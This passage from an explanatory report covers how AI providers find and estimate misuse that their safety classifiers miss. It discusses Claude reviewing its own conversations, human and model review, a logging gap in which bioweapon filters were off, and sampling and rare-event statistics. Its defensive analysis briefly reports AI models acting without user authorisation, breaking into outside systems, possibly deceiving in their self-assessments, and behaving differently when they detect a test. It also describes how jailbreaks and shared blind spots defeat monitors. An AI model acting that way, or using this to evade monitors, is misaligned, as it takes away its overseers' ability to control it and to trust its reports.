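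However, this supply leaves out the other 945,000 exchanges in the million. They would never reach the larger classifier, so a harmful request that the probe scored low would get no second look. For the earlier cascade, the researchers set the escalation threshold so that it caught the vast majority of their recorded attacks. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that the threshold would catch attacks unlike the recorded ones.

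### Self-assessment

In October 2026 Anthropic described a second look that covers the whole conversation and does not depend on an earlier score. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, call the technique self-assessment. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

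The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory. A separate safety model would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the technique, reports that the additional computation is under 2%. The user never sees the exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

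On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another model, so if the stronger classifier failed to recognize some kind of harm, they would not show whether self-assessment missed it too.

A 1% false-positive rate is tolerable in a filter that only picks exchanges for review, though it would be far too high in one that blocks them. If the 78% is true recall, self-assessment in the worked example would find about 211 of the 270 misses among the allowed exchanges, along with some 9,990 false alarms. Reading the near-miss band takes about the same effort (9,000 exchanges) but finds only 90 misses, because the other 180 have scores below the band.

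That calculation is generous, since exchanges that got past one classifier are probably harder than average for another. But nobody has to read all 10,000 flags. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the day's flags by organization each night and sends the safety team the accounts with several high-priority flags. A false alarm on one conversation therefore seldom matters, while an account that misuses the model all day stands out.

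That helps explain what the technique has found. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The Chinese report gives two cases. One customer using Claude through its programming interface accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led the company to a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to automate romance-and-investment scams. Self-assessment also caught attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train rival models, and some cases in which Claude had taken actions its user had not authorized.

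Anthropic says self-assessment has helped it improve its other classifiers. If Claude flags a conversation that a classifier allowed, the classifier may have missed a violation, whatever score it gave. Once checked, the conversation can serve as a test case or training example for that classifier.

### Whether a model can review itself

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model that produced the answer also reviews it. A separate classifier may be worse at following a subtle conversation, but it has not already been fooled by the jailbreak that worked on the main model. With self-assessment, the attacker's prompt is still in the model's context when it judges its answer. A prompt that persuaded Claude that it was helping a vaccine laboratory might still persuade it during the review.

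Claude's training is another reason for concern. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic first trained Claude to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it partly for matching that model's priority scores. Claude may therefore miss any type of harm that Mythos Preview fails to recognize. A model that had learned to deceive in its answers might also deceive in its assessments.

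In the worked example, the classifier misses 270 of the 670 harmful exchanges, and self-assessment with 78% recall would miss about 147 of the 670. If the two made their errors independently, both would miss only about 59 exchanges. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, both would miss all 147. Self-assessment would therefore find between 123 and 211 of the classifier's misses, and even 123 is more than the band contains. But the provider could not tell from the two sets of flags which figure was right, because exchanges that both miss appear in neither set.

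There is some evidence that the overlap is incomplete. The most direct is the large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, though it shows only that Claude can detect some things its classifiers can't. Cunningham and colleagues also found that adding a probe brought more variety of error than adding a second outside classifier, even though a probe takes its input from the model that wrote the answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the outside classifiers as prompted or specially fine-tuned Claude models, so they too may share weaknesses with Claude, even though they never took part in the conversation.

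A model may also recognize as harmful a request that it has just answered. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post on tests of misuse detectors, says that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence": what they will answer does not match what they would classify as harmful if asked. This mismatch is a flaw in a chatbot, but self-assessment depends on it. The post also argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models should catch subtler problems. Anthropic's tests of four sizes of model fit that prediction. According to the Chinese report, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, recall on fraud stayed at 80% or more, which suggests that the model was not simply matching memorized patterns.

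None of this helps much against an attacker who can see the result. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, it reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. Attackers learn from each block which wording failed, and they can keep rewording the request until something works. The company therefore runs the assessment in the background, where attackers can't see the result. This also limits the damage from shared blind spots, because attackers who can't test wordings against the reviewer can fool it only by luck.

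O'Shei suggests keeping both kinds of check, using self-assessment for subtle misuse over many turns and fixed outside controls that no prompt can change. The case for keeping both seems strong. Self-assessment is a good way to find misses that a classifier's scores don't reveal, but a provider that used it to certify that few misses remained would be relying on the independence that O'Shei questions.

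### User reports, human reviewers and old transcripts

Users can point out misses themselves. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in an independent tracker of company policies, notes that people can report a harmful answer to Anthropic by email or with the thumbs-down button. These reports are most useful for content that users did not want, such as abuse from a chatbot, because someone who asked for help with a weapon and got it has no reason to report it.

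Human review has long been part of the system. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, describes people auditing the automated classifiers and deciding edge cases. Volume limits how much people can review. If a reviewer needed two minutes per exchange, one day's near-miss band in the worked example would take 300 hours, or a full working day for nearly 38 people. Reviewers also make mistakes, so any estimate of missed harm has to allow for them.

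Providers therefore filter the queue before people see it, which can remove the cases they are looking for. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) summarizes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude for misbehavior by the model. Monitoring models flag suspicious sessions, a second automated stage removes common false alarms, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. The filtering stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the true positives. Thezvi points out that this is tolerable if the losses are random, because repeated misbehavior will still surface. If the losses follow a pattern, one type of misbehavior could go unseen indefinitely.

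The monitoring also skips some traffic completely, including steps in which the model uses no tools. Thezvi would give every output at least a small chance of random review, however harmless it looks. The same rule would suit a classifier log, where nobody would otherwise check the lowest-scoring entries.

A provider can also return to old traffic with a better model or more time. Anthropic notes that offline classifiers don't have the speed and computing limits of real-time ones and can outperform them. The company also planned to run its offline classifiers on traffic from its bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. This is a useful test of a second look because the provider knows the traffic contains attacks and can check whether the classifiers find them.

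Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the method of searching old records can matter. Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a partner had misconfigured. After an AI-assisted search for tests with internet access, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August.

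Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious. The transcripts were internal records rather than customer traffic, but the procedure is a cascade applied after the fact. Anthropic could find an eight-month-old failure this way only because it had kept the transcripts.

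### The logging gap of 2025–2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that for eleven months the company had no log of what its biological-weapons classifiers would have flagged in chats with contractors, who talk to Claude and rate its answers to supply training data. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms the contractors used from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

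The cause was a flag on the platforms' traffic, meant for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging. As a result, anything the classifiers might have caught "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Exempting traffic from blocking can be reasonable, as it is for vetted customers, but it is a reason to log more carefully, since the log is then the only safeguard left.

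Outside vendors had hired these contractors, and Anthropic had not vetted them itself. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone seeking a weapon could probably have gotten a job with one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer paid to try to make the model misbehave.

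The raw transcripts had survived, so Anthropic could rescore them. It ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message the people had sent, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 |
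| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read the 62, plus 30 others chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That result is reassuring about open requests for help but is weaker evidence about disguised ones. Sonnet 5 read what people wrote, not what Claude answered, and Anthropic had stopped judging prompts and responses separately after attackers exploited that separation. Contractors also had less need to disguise their requests because no classifier was blocking them, though they still had to get past the model's own refusals. And a sample of 30 is too small to rule out a problem that affects a few percent of the transcripts it came from.

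The delay is hard to excuse given the volume of traffic. At the 0.05% refusal rate from the trial of the cascade, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 refusals, and traffic that included deliberate attacks should have produced more. A count of flagged exchanges for each source of traffic would have shown zero where there should have been thousands. The provider would need to keep that count outside the system that the flag could turn off.

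Thezvi thinks Anthropic is right to worry most about similar mistakes elsewhere, and would now suspect that people who claimed to have got past the classifiers had bypassed them entirely rather than found a clever prompt. The report describes another such case, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had logs of that access, so it could check what the contractors had done.

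### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

Rescoring requires stored text, but storing it risks exposing private or confidential information. In the worked example, a provider that stores the near-miss band for review keeps 8,910 harmless exchanges to find 90 harmful ones, and the harmless ones may include medical questions or a company's unreleased code. Storing everything would extend that risk to nearly a million exchanges a day.

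A provider can limit the exposure by keeping scores for all traffic and text only for the band. It can then still replay thresholds, but it loses the text of the 180 misses that scored lower. Also keeping the text of a small random share of the remaining traffic would preserve some of them, with a modest loss of privacy. The provider also has to choose how long to keep the text. If a weapon-builder's questions arrive over several months, a log that the provider erases after a few weeks will never contain the whole series.

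Some business customers go further and sign zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. Real-time classifiers can still block their traffic, but reviewers have nothing to read the next day. If a quarter of the traffic in the worked example came from such customers, and the misses were spread evenly, a team that read everything available in the band would find about 68 misses instead of 90. The misses may well be spread unevenly, and the provider can't check because it has no stored text from these customers.

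The loss is greatest for misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn, slow down or suspend users it suspects of violations, but the company often needs to see a series of exchanges to justify the suspicion. In November 2026 it released a partial remedy, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in public beta. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the product helps zero-retention customers spot misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

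This arrangement restores a searchable history and leaves it with the party that already had a right to the data. A customer could use it to detect a dishonest employee or a stolen account. It is less useful for improving the classifier, because Anthropic can examine a missed exchange only if the customer agrees to share the text.

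## Estimating missed harm from a sample

A second look can find individual misses, but it doesn't show how many others were missed. To estimate how many harmful exchanges got through in a day, a provider has to sample the allowed traffic, have people label the sample, and scale up the result. In the worked example, only 270 of 999,000 exchanges are harmful, and a total that small is hard to estimate by sampling.

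### What blocked content can't show

Suppose the provider's reviewers check only the 1,000 blocked exchanges and find 400 harmful ones, which gives a precision of 40%. Recall is 400 / (400 + M), where M is the number of misses, and the reviewers can't determine M from the blocked exchanges. With the same 40% precision, recall would be 100% if M were 0 and 10% if M were 3,600.

Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives examples from lending, bail and hiring. A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), such data cannot determine recall, or any other measure that conditions on the true outcome, without further assumptions. One common assumption is that a pattern fitted to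 the labelled cases also holds for the unlabelled ones. For a filter, that would mean using exchanges that scored above 0.80 to estimate how many of those that scored 0.05 are harmful, with no labels at that score to check the estimate.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes an example in which every model in a certain range would accept the same people, all of whom have positive outcomes. Repeated retraining within that range would provide no information about anyone else.

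An AI provider that has kept the text of its allowed exchanges can get the missing labels by paying people to read those exchanges. A bank has no similar option, because it can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Medicine has the same problem under the name of verification bias. Doctors seldom take a biopsy from a patient whose screening test was normal, so they rarely discover the cancers that the test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

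| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Diseased among those biopsied | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied most of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. If the biopsied patients are typical of their groups, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cases overall, or 57%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had this problem, called verification bias.

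### Measuring precision in live traffic

Reviewers can still compare two classifiers by checking only what each one flags. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections for offline evaluation, on stored data, and online evaluation. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to be abusive (1/0.52 ≈ 1.9).

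The comparison also shows that recall barely changed, even though nobody knows how many abusive images users uploaded. If H is that unknown number and each classifier sees the same images,

recall (new) / recall (old) = (found by new / H) / (found by old / H) = found by new / found by old

Reviewers can compare two classifiers' recall on the same traffic without knowing the total number of harmful exchanges, because that total cancels out of the ratio. In the worked example, a replacement classifier that blocked 520 exchanges, 400 of them harmful, would raise precision from 40% to 77%. Reviewers could confirm that recall was unchanged, but they could not tell whether it was 60% or 10%.

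Precision measured on one service doesn't carry over to another, because it depends on prevalence and on the threshold. At fal, an early tester of the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. Another early tester, invideo AI, reported that one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two companies have different users and counted different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that the classifier worked worse at invideo AI.

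To measure recall, a developer needs images already known to be abusive. OpenAI got access to such images from past cases through the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images are typical, the classifier misses abuse of Black children between 2.5 and 4 times as often as abuse of children in those other groups. A provider can't tell whose abuse goes undetected from the fact that its classifier finds "roughly the same number" of images as an older tool, so a provider that can label such groups should estimate its misses separately for each.

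Unlike live traffic, test sets also have the weakness that someone chose their contents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports the recall of its image filters on prompts written to produce forbidden images, and warns that these prompts don't represent production traffic. The filters caught 658 of 685 forbidden images (96.1%) from the model's standard mode, but only 406 of 464 (87.5%) from its thinking mode, which reasons before drawing. Thinking mode turned many of the bad requests into safe images, so OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly to get enough violations to measure. The filters and prompts were the same for both modes, but recall differed by almost nine percentage points because the images reaching the filters were different. Recall on live traffic could differ by more.

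### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

The alternative is to label a random sample of what the filter allowed. The provider in the example could divide the allowed exchanges into the three score bands, draw 900 at random from each, and have people label all 2,700. Each harmful exchange found in the near-miss band counts as 10 in the estimate, because reviewers read one in 10 there, while each one found in the lowest band counts as 1,000.

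More generally, let yᵢ be 1 if exchange i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let πᵢ be the chance that the provider selects it for review. The estimated number of misses is

M̂ = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over the labelled exchanges

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many samples. Exchange i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and adds yᵢ / πᵢ when it does, so its average contribution is πᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ = yᵢ. Adding these averages over all the allowed exchanges gives the true number of misses. Cronin and Vickers' corrected figure of 57% comes from the same kind of weighting, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes introduced to medicine in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends it to patients who have had three screening tests. A provider whose cascade gives each exchange several scores could similarly group exchanges by all of those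 scores.

With 900 labels in each band, the provider could expect the following:

| Score | Items | Weight of each label | Expected harmful finds | Average estimate of misses | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 9,000 | 10 | 9 | 90 | 900 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 90,000 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Below 0.20 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 90 | 90,000 |
| All allowed traffic | 999,000 | | about 10 | 270 | 99,900 |

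The variance in each band is approximately the squared weight times the expected number of finds. The square root of the summed variances is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. Here it is about 316, more than the 270 misses the provider is trying to count.

Nine-tenths of the variance comes from the lowest band. On about 91% of days, reviewers would find nothing harmful there and would underestimate the number of misses. On 37% of days they would find nothing in the middle band either, and would estimate about 90 misses and about 82% recall, as if they had read only the near-miss band. True recall is 60% every day. On about one day in 12, they would find at least one harmful exchange in the lowest band, which would add at least 1,000 to the estimated number of misses and push estimated recall below 30%.

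Medical researchers face the same instability. In Cronin and Vickers' example, finding one fewer diseased patient among the 40 with normal scans can raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive test. In each study they estimated the probability that a diseased person scores higher than a healthy one. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. The correction removed the bias, but the result was no more precise than a study of about 100 people who all had the definitive test.

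The weights are also right only if selection within each band is random. Doctors may biopsy a patient with a normal scan because something else worries them, and reviewers may likewise choose exchanges that look suspicious or that a user has reported. Those exchanges are more likely to be harmful, so giving each a weight of 1,000 would greatly exaggerate the total. Weighting also can't account for exchanges that the provider didn't store, since they can't be selected, so the estimate leaves out customers with zero-retention contracts.

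### Pooling days and moving labels

The simplest way to reduce the error is to combine several days. If traffic and the classifier stay the same, averaging 30 days of samples reduces the standard error by a factor of √30, from 316 to about 58. That takes 81,000 labels, or 2,700 hours of work at two minutes each. Averaging also hides changes during the month. If a new jailbreak doubled the number of misses in the last three days, the monthly average would rise by only 10%.

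Moving labels between bands also helps. Taking 900 labels from each band gives a standard error of about 316, the same as drawing 2,700 labels at random from all allowed traffic, because the example has the same number of misses in each band. But with the equal split, reviewers find about 10 harmful exchanges a day instead of 0.7, which gives the provider more to learn from.

To minimize the error, the number of labels in each band should be proportional to

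N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of exchanges in the band and p is the share that are harmful. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. In the example, it assigns about 190 labels to the near-miss band, 603 to the middle band and 1,907 to the lowest. The standard error falls from 316 to 245, an improvement that would otherwise take about two-thirds more labels. The provider doesn't know p in advance, but it can use a rough figure from earlier samples. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, because the weights depend only on the selection chances, which the provider sets itself.

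With both changes, the standard error for a month is about 45. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 180 to 360 misses a day, which would put recall between 53% and 69%. That estimate is useful, but reviewers would find only about 81 harmful exchanges in the month, compared with 300 under the equal split. A provider should read the near-miss band if it wants examples for retraining, but to measure recall it has to spend most of its effort on exchanges that look completely harmless.

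### The rule of three

Reviewers often find nothing harmful in the lowest band. The estimate for that band and its estimated variance are then both zero, which makes the result look much more certain than it is. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a cervical cancer test because the researchers had found no false negatives. One false negative would have cut that figure to 70%.

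The rule of three gives a better reading of a zero. If a share p of the exchanges in a band are harmful, the chance of finding none in n random labels is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a zero at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 900 labels, p could be as high as 1 in 300. In a band of 900,000 exchanges, that allows for about 3,000 misses a day. The true number is 90, but a provider that knew only of the zero could not rule out a recall of around 11%.

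Lowering the limit requires reviewers to label many exchanges. To show that the lowest band has no more than 300 misses a day, they would need to label 9,000 exchanges from it and find none that are harmful. They would probably find at least one even though the claim is true, because a sample that size would contain 0.9 harmful exchanges on average at the real rate. By the same rule, the 30 random transcripts that Anthropic's staff read after the logging gap are consistent with misuse in up to about 10% of the transcripts they were drawn from.

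### Reviewers who make mistakes

The estimate assumes that the labels are correct. If a reviewer wrongly marked 1% of harmless exchanges as harmful, the 900 labels in the lowest band would include about nine false alarms. At a weight of 1,000 each, they would add about 9,000 false misses to the estimate. Reviewers mark few exchanges as harmful, so the provider can have two or three other people check each one. These checks remove most of the false alarms, but they don't find harmful exchanges that the first reviewer marked as harmless.

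A model can label all 999,000 allowed exchanges, but then rechecking every flag is a large job. In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such cases. Let q be the share of exchanges the reviewer flags, s its sensitivity (the medical word for recall) and f its false-positive rate. If p is the true share that are harmful, then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

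p = (q − f) / (s − f)

A reviewer as accurate as self-assessment, with a sensitivity of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, would flag about 10,198 of the 999,000 allowed exchanges. The formula subtracts 1% of 999,000 from that count, which leaves 208, then divides by 0.77, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, to recover the true figure of 270 missed harmful exchanges.

The calculation works only because both error rates are exactly right. Suppose the reviewer's real false-positive rate is 0.98%, but the provider still uses 1% in the formula. The reviewer now flags about 9,998 exchanges, eight more than the 9,990 the formula subtracts, and the estimate is 11 misses. If the real rate were 1.02%, the estimate would be 529, and at 0.97% it would be negative. Errors in the sensitivity change the estimate far less. If the real sensitivity were 70% instead of 78%, the formula would return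 242.

To measure the false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, the provider would need about 250,000 exchanges that it knew were harmless and that resembled current traffic. The correction is much more reliable in the near-miss band, where 1% of exchanges are harmful, because the same 0.02-point error changes the estimate there from 90 to 88.

Typical model reviewers are not accurate enough to measure missed harm across the whole stream. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) found that GPT-5-Nano agreed with human labels on 92% and 93% of items in two public safety datasets. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge, but at a miss rate of 0.027%, even a reviewer with a much lower error rate would make far more mistakes than there are real misses.

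Sandoval and Topcu also estimate miss rates with a probe that gives the probability that a classifier was wrong to allow each item. Averaging these probabilities estimates the share of allowed items that are harmful, with no new labels. This works if the probe is calibrated. Its expected calibration error on test data was only 0.011 to 0.014, but an error of 0.011 in the same direction across 999,000 exchanges would put the estimate off by about 11,000 exchanges. The average is therefore more useful on traffic with frequent errors than for counting a few hundred misses in a million.

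### Combining model labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses many model labels without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals from a small set of real measurements and a large set of predictions, with no assumptions about the model that made the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight λ. In words,

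estimate = λ × (average model label on the unlabelled items) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the items that people labelled

The first part is the model's answer, scaled by λ. The second part uses the human labels to measure how far off that answer is. If the model flags too much, the excess raises the first part and lowers the second by the same amount on average, so it cancels out. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, as long as people correctly label a random sample. If λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

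The method guarantees a valid estimate, but the gain in precision depends on the model and may be almost nothing when harm is rare. Suppose people label 2,700 random exchanges from the allowed traffic, and the model reviewer with 78% sensitivity labels the rest. With λ at 0, the standard error is 316. With λ at 1, it rises to about 1,900, because the estimate must now also correct for nearly 10,000 false alarms using the small human sample. The best value of λ, about 0.02, lowers the standard error only to 314, so nearly a million model labels improve precision about as much as 40 more human labels would. In the near-miss band, where harm is more common, the same reviewer would cut the variance by roughly a third.

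The provider can get much more from the model by using its flags to decide which exchanges people should read. The flags split the allowed traffic into about 10,200 flagged exchanges, 211 of them harmful, and 989,000 unflagged ones, 59 of them harmful. Under Neyman's rule, about 430 of the 2,700 human labels would then go to the flagged group and 2,270 to the rest.

| How the provider uses 2,700 human labels | Standard error | Expected harmful finds |
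|---|---|---|
| Random sample of allowed traffic | 316 | 0.7 |
| 900 in each score band | 316 | 10 |
| Neyman's rule across score bands | 245 | 2.7 |
| Neyman's rule across flagged and unflagged exchanges | 175 | 9 |

This last design has the smallest error and still finds almost as many harmful exchanges as the equal split. It also doesn't depend on knowing the model's error rates. If the model caught fewer misses than expected, more of them would be in the unflagged group, but people also sample that group, so the estimate would stay unbiased, though its standard error would rise. For a provider that already runs a model over its allowed traffic, this seems the best use of a limited number of human labels.

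### From common near misses to rare disasters

Sampling can estimate the rate of misses that happen dozens of times a day, but it is useless for an event that happens once in a billion exchanges, such as an answer that gives someone a working recipe for a chemical weapon. A provider would like to forecast such events before the first one occurs.

Road engineers have a similar problem, because crashes at any one junction are so rare that it can take years to count enough of them. They can use near misses instead by applying extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values. Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko (2006) did this for right-angle collisions at junctions with traffic lights. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and another arriving there, where a time of zero means a collision.

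The method takes the shortest gap in each period of observation, fits a curve to those values, and reads off the chance that the gap reaches zero. With one of the standard curves, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of a crash in an hour is

P = 1 − exp(−e^(−m/s))

where m is the most common value of the hour's shortest gap and s describes how much that value varies. For a junction with an m of 3 seconds and an s of 0.5, P is about 0.25%, or one crash in 400 hours. If s were 0.6, it would be one crash in 150 hours. A small error in the measured spread thus becomes a large error in the forecast. At seven of the 12 junctions in the study, the forecast fell within the range that past crashes supported, though the short observation period left the forecasts very uncertain.

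This is a sounder way to use near misses than Heinrich's fixed ratio, because the curve comes from the junction's own data and the gap measures how close a crash was. A classifier score doesn't measure how close an event came to causing harm, so extrapolating from scores of 0.6 and 0.7 would forecast how often high scores occur, not how often injuries occur.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a better measure for language models, the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behavior. A model's answers vary at random, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on another try. The probability can be tiny but measurable even for a request that has never succeeded, and a value of 1 means that the behavior always occurs.

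To make a forecast, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel-type tail, then

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. The researchers fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The highest score to expect among n requests is then −(log n + b) / a, which converts back into a probability.

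Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The method assumes it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced no successes.

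Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model generate 100,000 requests for each, made forecasts from as few as 100, and compared the forecasts with the worst of up to 90,000 other requests. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast 90,000. A forecast that is too low would falsely reassure a provider. This happened with 34% of the forecasts, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

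The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors amounted to less than two percentage points. Still, the difference between a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance matters greatly to a company that handles billions of requests.

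Most of those tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which takes little computation. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and checked them for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time. They were also more accurate on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down.

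The method can fail in several ways. A line fitted to ten points can change a lot with a different test sample, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The researchers forecast for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They also drew the test and the later requests from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when they learn what works. If a provider tested only clumsy jailbreaks, its forecast would extrapolate only to more effective jailbreaks of the same kind, and a new kind of attack could succeed at once.

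Jones and colleagues suggest using the method to monitor a model after release, tracking the highest elicitation probability so far as a measure of how close the model is to the behavior. A provider could then treat some refused requests as near misses in the engineering sense. For example, the model might have refused two requests in the near-miss band, but if repeated sampling showed that one would succeed once in 50 tries and the other once in a million, the provider would know which had come closer to causing harm.

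Real conversations are a better starting point than invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues past conversations from their openings, with identifying details removed, by writing the next response. Reviewers audit these responses, so the developer can publish an expected rate of misbehavior before release and later compare it with the rate users encounter.

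The choice of setting matters because models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved the results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. A forecast based on these tests would have overstated failures in real use, but other tests could understate them.

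## Why a fixed threshold stops meaning the same thing

An estimate of recall holds only for the days the provider sampled. The provider in the worked example could keep its threshold at 0.80 for a year and still find that recall had halved or false positives had multiplied. This is threshold drift, a change in the error rates that a threshold produces. People cause some drift by moving the threshold, but it also happens when nobody changes the filter, because the error rates depend on what users send and on the models that produce the scores.

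To separate the causes, let x be the content of an exchange, and let y be 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The distribution of traffic splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes how common each kind of content is, and p(y | x) is the chance that a given piece of content is harmful. The prevalence of harmful content is given by p(y), and p(x | y) describes what harmful and harmless content look like. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts the main kinds of shift by which of these distributions changes.

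### Users ask about different things

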